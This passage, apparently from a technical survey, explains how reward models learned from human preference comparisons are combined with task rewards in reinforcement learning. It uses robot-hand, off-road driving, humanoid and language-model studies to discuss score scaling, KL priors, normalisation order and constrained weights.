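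The comparisons also don't determine the scale of the scores. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a "rationality coefficient", which multiplies the scores and represents how precisely a labeller perceives them. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 with a coefficient of 1 predict the same choices as scores of 12 and 4 with a coefficient of 0.1. Researchers can't separate the coefficient from the scale without some reward whose values they already know. They usually set the coefficient to 1, so the differences between scores also reflect how consistent the labellers are. The best-fitting difference is 0.85 if 70% of labellers choose the curled grip and 2.94 if 95% do. If all of them do, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so only a penalty or the end of training limits the difference.

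Multiplying the learned score by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best if that score is the only reward, but when it is a regulariser, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling its weight against the task reward. A reward model retrained on more consistent answers could therefore restrain the policy more strongly at the same nominal weight, so engineers need to fix the scale of the scores before they choose the weight.

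Perfectly consistent answers only rank the outcomes, so they can also leave the best action undetermined. Knox and colleagues compare a safe action that scores 0 with a gamble that is equally likely to score 11 or −10. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A labeller who never errs ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the answers can't show which action is right.

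### Summed reward or regret

Summing rewards also assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The summed score favours the first clip because it penalises the scrape but not the coming crash, although most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

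They propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V be the total reward that the best policy would collect from a given state onwards. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

and the chance of preferring one clip is the logistic function of the other clip's regret minus its own. Take the robot that loses a point per step, five steps from its goal. Two steps towards the goal score −2 and leave three to go, so regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away also score −2 but leave seven to go, which makes regret 4. The summed model predicts an even split between the clips, while the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the clip that moves towards the goal.

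To test this on people, the researchers taught Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, gaining $50 at its destination and losing $50 if it hits a sheep. After removing workers who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing, equivalent to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer people chose. The regret model describes these choices better, but neither model predicts them with much confidence.

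With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than those learned with the summed model. With about 180 or more, both always did. The summed model had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences specifically to help it. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy that acted at random.

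How much this matters for a regulariser depends on what the labellers compare. The two models make identical predictions if both runs start in the same state, have predictable dynamics and continue to the end, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also explains. The difficulty therefore arises mainly when labellers compare clips cut from the middle of a run. For example, a clip that ends with a hand's fingers about to slip off the cap looks bad, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

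The regret model also has drawbacks. It assumes that viewers can recognise the best behaviour, and computing V requires the best policy for a reward that the network is still learning. Knox and colleagues approximated V using a set of policies trained beforehand. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, in which viewers extrapolate from a clip to what will probably follow, without making all of the regret model's assumptions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the regret model to text, arguing that people judge unfinished reasoning by where they expect it to lead.

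*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people judge by regret but engineers treat the function learned from their preferences as a reward. That function would then approximate the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. As a regulariser, it would penalise each suboptimal action. Shifting its mean to zero would give good actions small positive rewards, and a longer run could collect more of them.

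### What the model can see

Labellers usually watch a video, while the reward model often receives numbers from the simulator. Engineers have to decide which numbers to include.

One option is to give the reward model only the body's movement, such as joint angles and speeds. These have the same format in every task, so one model can serve many tasks, which was the aim of Ding and colleagues with their "universal" prior for robot hands. But these inputs leave out the context that can make a movement odd. An open, flat palm is natural for pushing a door and strange for holding a pen, but a model given only the hand's movement must score it the same in both tasks. If the model trains on labels from both, that score will settle somewhere in between. Fingers that close neatly on empty air beside the pen would also score well.

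A reward model that is given everything, including the positions of the pen and cap, can learn to score the distance between them if labellers tend to choose runs in which the cap comes off sooner. The task reward already scores that distance. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) distinguishes nuisance variables, which are among the model's inputs but don't affect the true reward, from features that affect the true reward but are missing from the inputs. Cutting down the inputs removes nuisance variables but may also remove relevant features.

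The *HumanTracker* model receives 539 numbers per frame, so the camera angle can't affect its score. Seventy describe the recorded motion the robot should copy, so the model can judge both how well the robot follows it and whether the movement looks plausible. The rest describe the robot, including the contact and force at each foot. Removing the measured contact data reduced agreement with human judges most clearly for kneeling, rolling and other movements on the ground. A real robot may be unable to measure some of these quantities, in which case the score would work only in simulation.

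### Reasons and penalties in an off-road study

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested several ways of training a reward model used only to supplement a task reward. Their simulated robot had to drive across open ground to a goal while avoiding obstacles. They collected answers to 350 queries, each showing two runs with the same start, goal and obstacles, and used 90% for training and 10% for validation. The labeller chose the better run and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". So the study concerns what people prefer and doesn't test whether the driving resembles a person's.

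The reward model was a small network with one hidden layer. From features such as progress, distance to the goal and closeness to obstacles, it produced a score for each step and a prediction of which reasons the labeller had ticked. Its loss had three parts:

loss = preference loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × regularisation

The regularisation term averages the square of each step's score and the square of the change from one step to the next, so it favours small scores that vary smoothly over time. The researchers added it because comparisons don't determine the step scores uniquely. In principle, even a tiny penalty can also move the average score towards zero, because adding a constant to every step's score doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length.

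After training the reward model, they froze it, normalised its score and the task reward, and trained policies on the task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the score. Three annotators then compared matched runs without knowing which policy had produced each run, and could skip a pair.

| Weight | Reward model trained with | Clearance from obstacles | Path length | Success | Chosen by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
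| 0.1 | Preferences only | 1.82 | 11.44 | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Preferences and reasons | 1.90 | 11.25 | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | Preferences and regularisation | 1.80 | 11.16 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | All three | 1.99 | 11.29 | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Preferences only | 1.78 | 11.72 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | Preferences and reasons | 2.01 | 11.65 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 0.2 | Preferences and regularisation | 2.05 | 12.04 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
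| 0.2 | All three | 2.18 | 11.20 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to preferences alone helped, but regularisation without reasons matched or beat the full method on several measures. Its rating was slightly higher at both weights, with a shorter path at the lower weight and more successes at the higher one. The full method kept more distance from obstacles at both weights. Since regularisation needs no extra work from labellers, the case for collecting reasons looks weak here, unless engineers want them to help interpret the score.

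These differences are small given the amount of data. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with two batches of 30 runs per policy. If so, the gap between 81.7% and 73.3% is five runs out of 60. The ratings of the two methods differ by less than two percentage points, while the annotators' own figures typically varied by four to eight. A penalty with a weight of only 0.001 also made a surprisingly large difference, and the result needs repeating.

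The blind ratings are probably weak evidence of whether the learned score improved on the task reward alone. At each weight, the preferences-only policy's share is close to 100 minus the average share of the other three policies, so the annotators seem to have compared those three with it. In a separate test, a policy trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 67.5% of runs, compared with 77.5% with a learned score at weight 0.2. The preferences-only models in the table did no better than the task reward alone. Because the reward model's inputs included progress and distance to the goal, some of the extra successes may reflect a better description of the task instead of a better driving style.

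### Testing on held-out comparisons

A network can memorise a few hundred answers, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will predict new ones. Researchers therefore set some comparisons aside and check the model's predictions on them. The simplest measure is the share of held-out pairs on which the model scores the labeller's chosen trajectory higher. The held-out loss also penalises misplaced confidence. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the answers for each of their three models, and adjusted a penalty on the network's weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

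The held-out set has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the reward model's accuracy. Nayak and colleagues had 35 validation queries. If a model agreed with the labeller on 28 of them (80%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 90%. Two clips from the same recording can be almost identical, so putting one in the training set and the other in the held-out set would reward memorisation.

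In *HumanTracker*, six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics compared 6,000 pairs of clips, each showing two of four policies copying the same human motion. The team mirrored each pair left to right to double the data, kept all clips from one recording on the same side of an 80/20 split, and tested only on unmirrored pairs with a clear winner. They then compared the learned score, HumanScore, with fixed formulas for motion quality.

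| Measure | Agreement with judges | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HumanScore (learned) | 90.8% | 87.4–93.8% |
| Keypoint position error | 84.1% | 79.7–88.0% |
| Joint velocity error | 84.0% | 79.8–87.9% |
| Joint angle error | 80.5% | 76.0–84.8% |
| Foot contact accuracy | 78.8% | 73.7–83.6% |
| Average jerk | 72.3% | 67.5–76.9% |
| Average joint acceleration | 69.3% | 64.2–74.1% |

HumanScore made about 40% fewer errors than the best fixed formula. Smoothness formulas, which engineers often use as hand-written penalties, did worst. However, the learned score had access to pose, speed, contact and force together, while each formula measured only one thing. A weighted combination of the formulas, fitted to the same labels, would be a fairer comparison, which the researchers list as future work.

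The judges also followed an ordered checklist, looking first for falls and failures and then comparing jitter, foot sliding, consistency of movement and naturalness. This probably made their answers easier to predict than free judgements of what looks human. Most pairs were judged only once, so there is no figure for how often two judges would have agreed, and it is hard to know how close 90.8% comes to the best possible.

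A more serious concern for a regulariser is that the model could do well by recognising which policy made a clip and remembering which policy usually wins. The four policies differ greatly in quality, with average HumanScores on everyday movements ranging from 2.4 to 54.7 out of 100. The researchers gave every pairing of policies equal weight, which stops one matchup from dominating the result but doesn't rule out this shortcut, because the same four policies appear in training and testing. Holding out all clips from one policy would test for the shortcut. It would also be closer to fine-tuning, where the reward model constantly scores a policy that did not exist when people made the comparisons.

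Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that a reward model trained alongside one policy may fail when used to train a completely new one. A direct check is therefore to train a policy on the learned score and have people judge the result. *HumanTracker* uses its score only for evaluation and warns that a policy trained to maximise the score could exploit its errors. It says that using the score as a reward would require explicit regularisation and a separate human evaluation.

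## Combining the reward model with the task reward

In symbols, the weighted sum of task reward and learned score is

combined reward = R_task + α × R_H

The weight α sets how much task reward is worth giving up for a higher learned score, R_H. The robot-hand study and the off-road study both used this form, but they used different methods to put the task reward and R_H on a common scale.

### One training step

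Suppose a policy already uncaps the pen but crosses its fingers. Fine-tuning it with PPO repeats five steps:

1. The policy controls the simulated hands for a while, and the program records every state and action.
2. The program scores the recording twice. At each time step, the task formula gives one number and the reward model gives another. The reward model that Ding and colleagues trained looks at joint positions and joint commands over eight frames, about a third of a second.
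3. The program brings the two scores to a comparable scale.
4. It multiplies the learned score by α and adds it to the task reward.
5. PPO estimates whether the combined reward that followed each action was higher or lower than usual for that situation. It then makes the action more or less likely, within a limit on how far one update can change its probability.

The reward model stays fixed during these steps. Ding and colleagues ran four rounds of fine-tuning, and between rounds they collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model.

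In the third step, they multiply the learned score by *c*, the size of a running average of the task reward. The last layer of their reward model keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the learned term never adds or subtracts more than α times *c*.

In an invented example, α is 0.1, the average task reward is 0.8, and the learned scores are −0.6 for crossed fingers and 0.5 for curled ones. Crossing the fingers changes the reward by 0.1 × 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.048 per time step, and curling them changes it by +0.040. The pen formula adds 5 for each unit of distance between pen and cap. The policy will therefore keep crossing its fingers only if that gains an extra 0.088 per step in some other way, for example by keeping the cap about 0.018 further from the pen.

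### How a penalty becomes a prior

If training also includes a KL penalty, the learned score has a second interpretation, as a change to the reference policy itself.

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces behaviour y, π0(y) the reference policy's probability, R(y) the total reward, and β the strength of the KL penalty. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π0(y))]

Now define a policy π* that multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by e^(R/β):

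π*(y) = π0(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible policy is π* itself.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this formula to check their training. They took a reward they could compute exactly, estimated the reward π* would get by reweighting many samples from the reference policy, and compared it with the reward PPO had reached. A significant gap remained after two million training samples, but longer training largely closed it. The formula therefore describes the policy that training approaches, and a real policy may still be far from it when training ends.

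When the total reward is R_task + αR_H, the exponential splits into two factors:

π*(y) ∝ [π0(y) × e^(αR_H(y)/β)] × e^(R_task(y)/β)

The expression in square brackets, called the human prior here, is a reference policy tilted towards behaviour that people rated highly. Maximising the combined reward with a KL penalty to π0 is equivalent to maximising the task reward alone with an equally strong KL penalty to the human prior, because the two objectives differ only by a constant.

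The Bradley–Terry model gives the tilt a concrete meaning. Under that model, e^(R_H(A) − R_H(B)) is the odds that a labeller chooses A over B. If α equals β, the human prior's odds of A against B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the labeller's odds. If α is twice β, the labeller's odds enter squared. (This holds only while the scores keep their original scale.)

The fine-tuning objective that Ding and colleagues give has no KL penalty, although their paper's title mentions a human prior. The best policy under this objective is therefore the one with the largest combined reward, rather than a reference policy tilted towards higher reward. A short fine-tuning run may still leave the policy near its starting point.

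When chance affects what happens, the two objectives are still equivalent for every policy the robot can run, but the formula for the best policy may fail, because the human prior can give trajectories probabilities that no policy can produce. Suppose a hand can either tug the cap or ease it off, and the reference policy does each half the time. Easing always gets a learned score of 0. Tugging gets 1 if the cap is loose and −1 if it is stuck, and the two are equally likely. This example ignores the task reward and sets α equal to β.

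Under the human prior, the cap is then loose in 88% of tugs, since e^1 = 2.72 is much larger than e^−1 = 0.37, and the hand tugs in 61% of runs. But no action can loosen a stuck cap. Tugging and easing have the same expected score, so the best policy the robot can run still tugs half the time. A policy that took its action probabilities directly from the prior would choose gambles too often.

Text generation avoids this problem. As Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, a language model's action simply appends a token (a word or part of one) to the text. Any set of probabilities over texts therefore corresponds to some policy.

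### Three grips and one weight

An invented example shows how much depends on α. Let β be 0.2, and suppose the hand has only three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Reference policy | Task reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted grip | 0.6 | 1 | −2 |
| Natural grip | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Idle hand | 0.1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The twisted grip removes the cap fastest and looks worst. The reward model scores the idle hand highest because nothing about it looks wrong. With α = 0.2, the natural grip's total reward is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, so its weight in the formula is 0.3 × e^(1/0.2) = 44.5. The twisted grip's weight is 0.6 × e^(0.6/0.2) = 12.1, and the idle hand's is 0.1 × e^(0.3/0.2) = 0.4. Dividing each weight by the sum of the three gives the shares in the second row below.

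| α | Twisted grip | Natural grip | Idle hand | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 78% | 0.8% | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 98% | 2% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.00 |

The human prior gives the same result. At α = 0.2 it is 6% twisted grips, 61% natural grips and 33% idle hands, and the task reward removes nearly all the idle hands. At α = 2 the prior is 98% idle hands, and the task reward shifts only about half of the probability to the natural grip.

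The natural grip is the most common behaviour for any α between about 0.11 and 2.04. This wide range depends on the reference policy already using the natural grip fairly often. If it did so in only one run in a thousand, with 89.9% twisted grips and 10% idle hands, the natural grip's share would never exceed about 11%, because an α large enough to suppress the twisted grip lets the idle hand take its place. Raising α can't make up for a reference policy that almost never behaves naturally. In practice the problem is worse than the formula suggests, because training can reinforce only behaviour that the policy tries.

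A stronger KL penalty doesn't help here either. In the original example with α = 0.2, doubling β to 0.4 reduces the share of natural grips from 78% to 56% and brings the share of twisted grips back up to 41%, because most of the reference policy's grips are twisted.

### Fixing or scaling the weight in advance

A fixed α is easy to implement and report, but the engineer has to choose the right balance between task reward and learned score before training, and that balance has to stay right as the policy changes. Moskovitz and colleagues, who combine several reward models, point out that the best fixed weights also depend on how long training lasts. A weight that gives a good policy after an hour may give a worse one after a day, once the policy has found behaviour that scores well but isn't what the reward was meant to encourage.

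Scaling the learned score to the running task reward, as Ding and colleagues do, removes one practical difficulty. They fine-tuned policies for many tasks whose reward formulas produce numbers of very different sizes, and scaling lets a single α mean roughly the same thing in all of them. (They also tested different scalings of the learned score.)

The average task reward is an odd choice of scale, however. The pen formula contains a constant, −0.8, that has no effect on which policy is best if every run has the same length. With the hands and cap in the position described earlier, the reward is 0.91. Without the constant it would be 1.71, and the learned score would count almost twice as much. If the task reward averages close to zero, the regulariser has almost no effect, which could easily happen in a task that rewards only success, when success is still rare. The scale also changes during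 training. As the policy gets better at the task, *c* grows, and an awkward grip lowers the combined reward by more.

Dividing by the spread of the scores avoids the trouble with constants. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their reward model so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on texts from the reference policy. This sets the scale once, before training begins. But if the reference policy's outputs are nearly alike, dividing by the tiny spread of their scores will inflate trivial differences.

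The order in which engineers add and normalise the signals also matters. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) examines GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of attempts from the same starting point and rates each against the others. GRPO normalises each attempt's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Engineers can add the signals and then normalise the sum, or normalise each signal and then add the results.

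Suppose the task reward and the learned score are added before normalising, with α = 1. In one group, the task reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the score has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the score has a tenth of the task reward's influence on the update. In another group, every attempt removes the cap about equally well, so the task reward's standard deviation is 0.05. If the score's is still 0.1, the score has twice the task reward's influence. Normalising each signal before adding gives them equal influence in both groups, but the weight of a point of score relative to a point of task reward then varies between groups. It can also magnify unimportant differences in how fast the cap came off.

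The better order depends on the purpose. Adding the rewards before normalising preserves the trade-off the engineer specified, which is an advantage if the rewards' scales are meaningful. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalising first doesn't exactly preserve the original objective, but argue that it makes training more stable.

Their driving experiments compare both orders, with fixed and with automatically adjusted weights. They took a model that had learned to drive from recorded human driving and fine-tuned it on formulas for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and a mixture of progress, comfort and similar goals. They used no preference-trained reward model, but they faced the same problem of weighing one signal against another. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how far the planned path was from the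 human driver's over four seconds.

| Training | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Overall score | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.9% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2.5 |
| Equal fixed weights, add first | 62.5% | 0.97 | 0.45 | 9.1 |
| Equal fixed weights, normalise first | 66.1% | 0.95 | 0.49 | 7.2 |
| Tuned fixed weights, add first | 64.3% | 0.97 | 0.46 | 8.5 |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalise first | 76.5% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
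| Constraints, add first | 88.7% | 0.87 | 0.74 | 3.3 |
| Constraints, normalise first | 92.8% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 3.4 |

All four versions with fixed weights scored worse than the model before fine-tuning. They made more progress but were less safe, even when the researchers put 80% of the weight on staying within the drivable area. The researchers tried only two sets of weights, so a thorough search might have found better ones, but the need for such a search is the main drawback of fixed weights.

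### Replacing the weight with a target

The last two rows of the table come from a different approach. Instead of choosing a weight, the engineer states a target, and training adjusts the weight until the policy meets it. For the pen, the problem could be to maximise the task reward while keeping the average learned score at or above a threshold θ. The weight α then becomes a Lagrange multiplier, a price on missing the target, and changes after each batch of runs:

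new α = old α + step size × (θ − average learned score)

with zero as the lowest allowed value. If the score is too low, α rises. If the score is above the threshold, α falls and training concentrates on the task. Once α stops moving, the result is the additive objective again. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the link explicit in the other direction, by deriving its own fixed-weight reward from a constrained problem whose multiplier it holds constant.

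In the example of the three grips, a threshold θ of 0.5 would lead to an α of about 0.22 and a policy that uses the natural grip in 83% of runs. The engineer has to guess θ instead of α, and a bad guess does just as much harm. The natural grip scores 1, so a threshold of 1.2 is achievable only if at least 40% of the hands are idle. If the threshold were above 1.5, no policy could reach it, and α would rise for as long as training continued.

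A threshold in the reward model's own units is hard to interpret. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by counting violations, so a threshold of 1% means at most one run in a hundred may leave the drivable area. A learned score could be treated similarly. For example, the engineer might require the fine-tuned policy to win at least 70% of comparisons with the policy before fine-tuning, as predicted by the reward model. People could check this by making some of those comparisons themselves.

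In the driving experiments, constraints worked better than the fixed weights the researchers tried. Normalising first also improved the constrained version, most clearly on a second, harder set of scenes, where the overall score rose from 0.44 to 0.52. But neither constrained version met its targets on the test scenes. The researchers had set a target of 99% compliance with each rule, and the better version stayed on the drivable area 92.8% of the time. Both constrained versions followed more of the rules than the model had before fine-tuning, but they drove less like the recorded humans.

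A simpler test by the same group shows how adding first can make the multipliers misleading. An agent crosses a grid while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, and may break each rule up to 1% of the time. When the researchers added first, the agent almost never broke either rule, even though the multipliers were small. The shared division had made the penalties' actual influence larger and more erratic than the multipliers. When they normalised first, the agent used its allowance.

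#### Which signal should be the constraint?

The engineer could also reverse the roles, requiring the hand to remove the cap in 95% of runs and, subject to that, maximising the learned score. This rules out the idle hand however highly the reward model scores it. Girgis and colleagues tested this approach on school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers and making correctness a constraint. With their largest model, 89% of answers were correct, at an average length of 257 tokens. A method without constraints produced answers half as long, but only 77% were correct. With the constraint still in place, correctness fell to 73% when the researchers added the signals together before normalising, so the constraint did not help by itself.

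The reversed form has a serious drawback for a preference-trained regulariser. Once the hand succeeds often enough, training works only to raise the learned score, even where that score is wrong.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small language model to continue conversations, using one automatic score for overlap with the wording of a human reply and another for matching its intent. When they trained on either score alone, the quality of the text first improved, then declined as the score continued to rise. They measured quality by averaging other automatic metrics, without human ratings. Their method uses constraints and aims to raise each score to the point where quality began to decline, but no further.

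An ordinary minimum threshold can't guarantee that the score stays at the target. Once the policy meets the threshold, the multiplier falls to zero, but the score may keep rising because it is correlated with something else that training rewards. Requiring the score to *equal* the target lets the multiplier become negative and pull the score back down. In the pen example, holding the average score at 0.9 would keep almost all the hands on the natural grip without rewarding the policy for making more of them idle.

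Moskovitz and colleagues find the turning points either by running several complete trainings and fitting a surface to the results, or by searching during a single run. Both methods need repeated measurements of true quality. They also found that the best combination of the two scores was not the pair of turning points found separately, so adding another reward model means measuring again. If people supply the measurements, the method reduces guesswork but requires more human judgements.

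#### Averages and instability

A constraint on an average allows bad runs as long as good ones make up for them. With the threshold of 0.5 in the pen example, about one run in six still ends in a twisted grip. The same concern applies to Safe RLHF, a method for language models that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises the helpfulness score while limiting the average harm score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later versions that replace the limit on the average with a high-probability guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of harm scores.

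Adjusting the policy and the multiplier together is also harder than training with a fixed weight, because the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and unstable than standard RLHF for this reason. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method of Moskovitz and colleagues and found that the smooth function used to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1 made them react so slowly that they stayed high long after the policy had met the constraint. Clipping them to this range worked better.

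*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that the mathematical guarantees apply to an average over the policies that training passes through, and that nobody can sensibly average the parameters of a large network. Engineers deploy the last policy, which the guarantees don't cover and which may be in the middle of a swing. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the policy breaks the limit. For the pen, the penalty would be a constant times the shortfall in the average learned score. This removes the moving multiplier, but the constant has to be large enough to matter, so the engineer again has to choose a weight.

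### One policy for many weights

The remaining option is to choose the weights after training. The program draws new weights at the start of each run and gives them to the policy as an extra input, so that one network learns to behave differently for different weights. An operator can then change the finished policy's behaviour by adjusting these weights.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, tested this on simulated humanoid robots that had to walk at a commanded speed and heading. The task reward had a fixed weight of 0.3. Five style terms shared a total weight of 1.0, which was divided at random in each run, usually with most of it going to one or two terms. The researchers wrote the style terms by hand, for energy use, arm swing, foot height, step width and smoothness, and nobody compared the resulting walks. The study is therefore about steering a policy with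 weights and doesn't test whether the styles look human.

To measure the steering, they raised one style's weight step by step and recorded the effect on that style and on the other four. They compared adding all the rewards before estimating how good each action was with making a separate estimate for each term and adding the estimates. (This is a different question from the one about normalising.)

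| Simulator | When the signals are added | Change in the intended style | Average change in the others | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before estimating | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| First | After estimating | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Second | Before estimating | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Second | After estimating | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.87 |

Later addition reduced the unwanted side effects in both simulators. In the first, it also halved the response to the controls and nearly halved the task reward, while in the second these losses were small. The two set-ups differ in robot, motion data and training details, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. Some controls worked poorly whichever style the operator wanted. With early addition in the first simulator, raising the weight on energy changed the other styles more, on average, than energy use, and the same was true of smoothness. Part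 of the reason is physical, since a robot that saves energy will probably also swing its arms less.

Falls also accounted for 7% to 8% of the evaluation in the first simulator for every method. A fixed task weight doesn't guarantee that the robot can walk with every combination of styles.

The same method could be used with a learned score. Engineers would draw α at random, say between 0 and 1, and train one pen policy across the whole range. They could then show people recordings made at several values of α that still remove the cap reliably, and keep the value whose behaviour people like best. This would let them choose α from observed behaviour instead of guessing it before training. The method assumes that one network can learn all the trade-offs about as well as separate networks would, which the comparison by Huang and colleagues was not designed to test. It also assumes that the range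 is well chosen. If the range includes values of α at which staying idle earns more reward than removing the cap, the network spends part of its training learning to be idle, and some of that habit may carry over to the values people use.

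## Experiments with robot hands, knives and simulated traffic

Few researchers have fine-tuned a policy on a task reward plus a score learned from human comparisons and then asked people to judge the result. Nayak and colleagues did so for off-road driving. Ding and colleagues' 2023 study of robot hands was larger. It covered 20 tasks, used no human demonstrations, and measured both how human the hands looked and how often they succeeded.

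### Four rounds of fine-tuning

The tasks come from the Bi-DexHands simulator. They include catching thrown objects, stacking blocks, opening doors, twisting the cap off a bottle and uncapping a pen. All but one of the tasks need two hands.

For each task, the researchers trained ten policies on the task reward, using their extra loss term to make them differ. Each policy trained for 20,000 episodes, or attempts. They checked the copies saved every 1,000 episodes, kept those that could do the task, and recorded five runs of each, which gave about 12,300 recordings. After watching the videos, they dropped three tasks that the policies could hardly do, leaving 17.

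Five labellers made 1,000 comparisons in each round. They watched two recordings of the same task side by side and chose the more human-like one, or "not sure" if they saw no clear difference.

The reward model receives data about one hand at a time. Its input is 24 joint positions and 20 joint commands from each of eight consecutive frames, 352 numbers in all. It receives no data about the object, the other hand or the movement of the hand's base. The researchers assumed that human-likeness in these tasks depends mostly on how the fingers move relative to each other.

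Labellers judged whole recordings of 20 to 600 time steps, but the reward model scores only eight steps at once. The researchers therefore slid an eight-step window along each recording and gave every window the recording's label. This turned 1,000 judgements into 100,000 to 200,000 training examples, which contain far less information than that many separate judgements would. If a robot hand crosses its fingers only in the last quarter of a recording judged less human-like, most windows from that recording show ordinary movement but are labelled "less human-like". Similar windows also occur in recordings judged more human-like, so these errors partly cancel, but they pull the scores closer together.

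The limits on the score give some protection against bad labels. Every score lies between −1 and 1, so however often the labels favour one kind of window, its score can exceed another's by at most 2. The model therefore can't put the probability of a preference above 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%.

In each later round, the policies trained for 5,000 more episodes from their previous state, now on the task reward plus the scaled learned score. The researchers recorded about 4,100 new runs, collected another 1,000 comparisons, added them to the old ones and trained the reward model further. They did this for four rounds.

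Ding and colleagues checked the reward model on ten sets of policies for each of two tasks, comparing its average scores with the labellers' preferences among the same sets. The scores and preferences broadly agreed. They don't report how often the model predicted the answer to a new comparison. That would be a stricter test, since a model can rank sets of policies correctly while often being wrong about individual runs.

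### What the labellers preferred

The same five people then used the same interface to compare recordings from the fine-tuned and original policies, with 500 judgements for each row of this table. The last column leaves out the "not sure" answers.

| Comparison | Fine-tuned policy chosen | Original policy chosen | Not sure | Fine-tuned share of clear choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1, 17 training tasks | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | 53% |
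| After round 4, 17 training tasks | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 73% |
| After round 4, four new tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 66% |

The gap after the first round could easily be chance. The gap after the fourth is about seven times its standard error if the judgements are independent. They aren't fully independent, since they come from five people and a limited set of policies, but the results for individual tasks show a similar pattern, with fine-tuned policies ahead on seven of the 17 tasks after one round and on 15 after four.

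The size of the effect depends on how one treats the "not sure" answers. Fine-tuned policies won nearly three-quarters of the clear choices, but in half of all comparisons the labellers saw no clear difference. The researchers had asked them to choose only when certain, so many "not sure" answers were to be expected. The "22.3% improvement" in the paper's introduction is the percentage-point difference between 35.7% and 13.4%.

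The pen task gave the strongest result. Its percentages correspond to 20 choices for the fine-tuned policies, none for the originals and seven "not sure". Most tasks received 20 to 30 judgements, too few to rank them reliably. But the overall result doesn't depend on the pen task, because the other 16 tasks average about 34% for the fine-tuned policies and 14% for the originals.

A more serious limitation is that the same five people were both labellers and evaluators. The evaluation therefore shows only that the policies moved towards what these five recognise as human-like. Other observers might disagree, as the judges in Milani and colleagues' study did about smooth movement. If all five labellers shared an unusual idea of how hands move, the evaluation would still count a policy that matched it as a success.

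Like the labels, the evaluation measures only which behaviour observers judge more human. It compares robots only with each other, not with recordings of people. Nobody tested whether viewers would mistake the robot hands for a person's, or asked viewers which hand they would rather work beside.

There was also no control group of policies that trained for the same extra time on the task reward alone, and more practice might by itself make some movements steadier. The nearly even result after round one suggests that a little extra training did not matter much, but the effect could be larger over several rounds.

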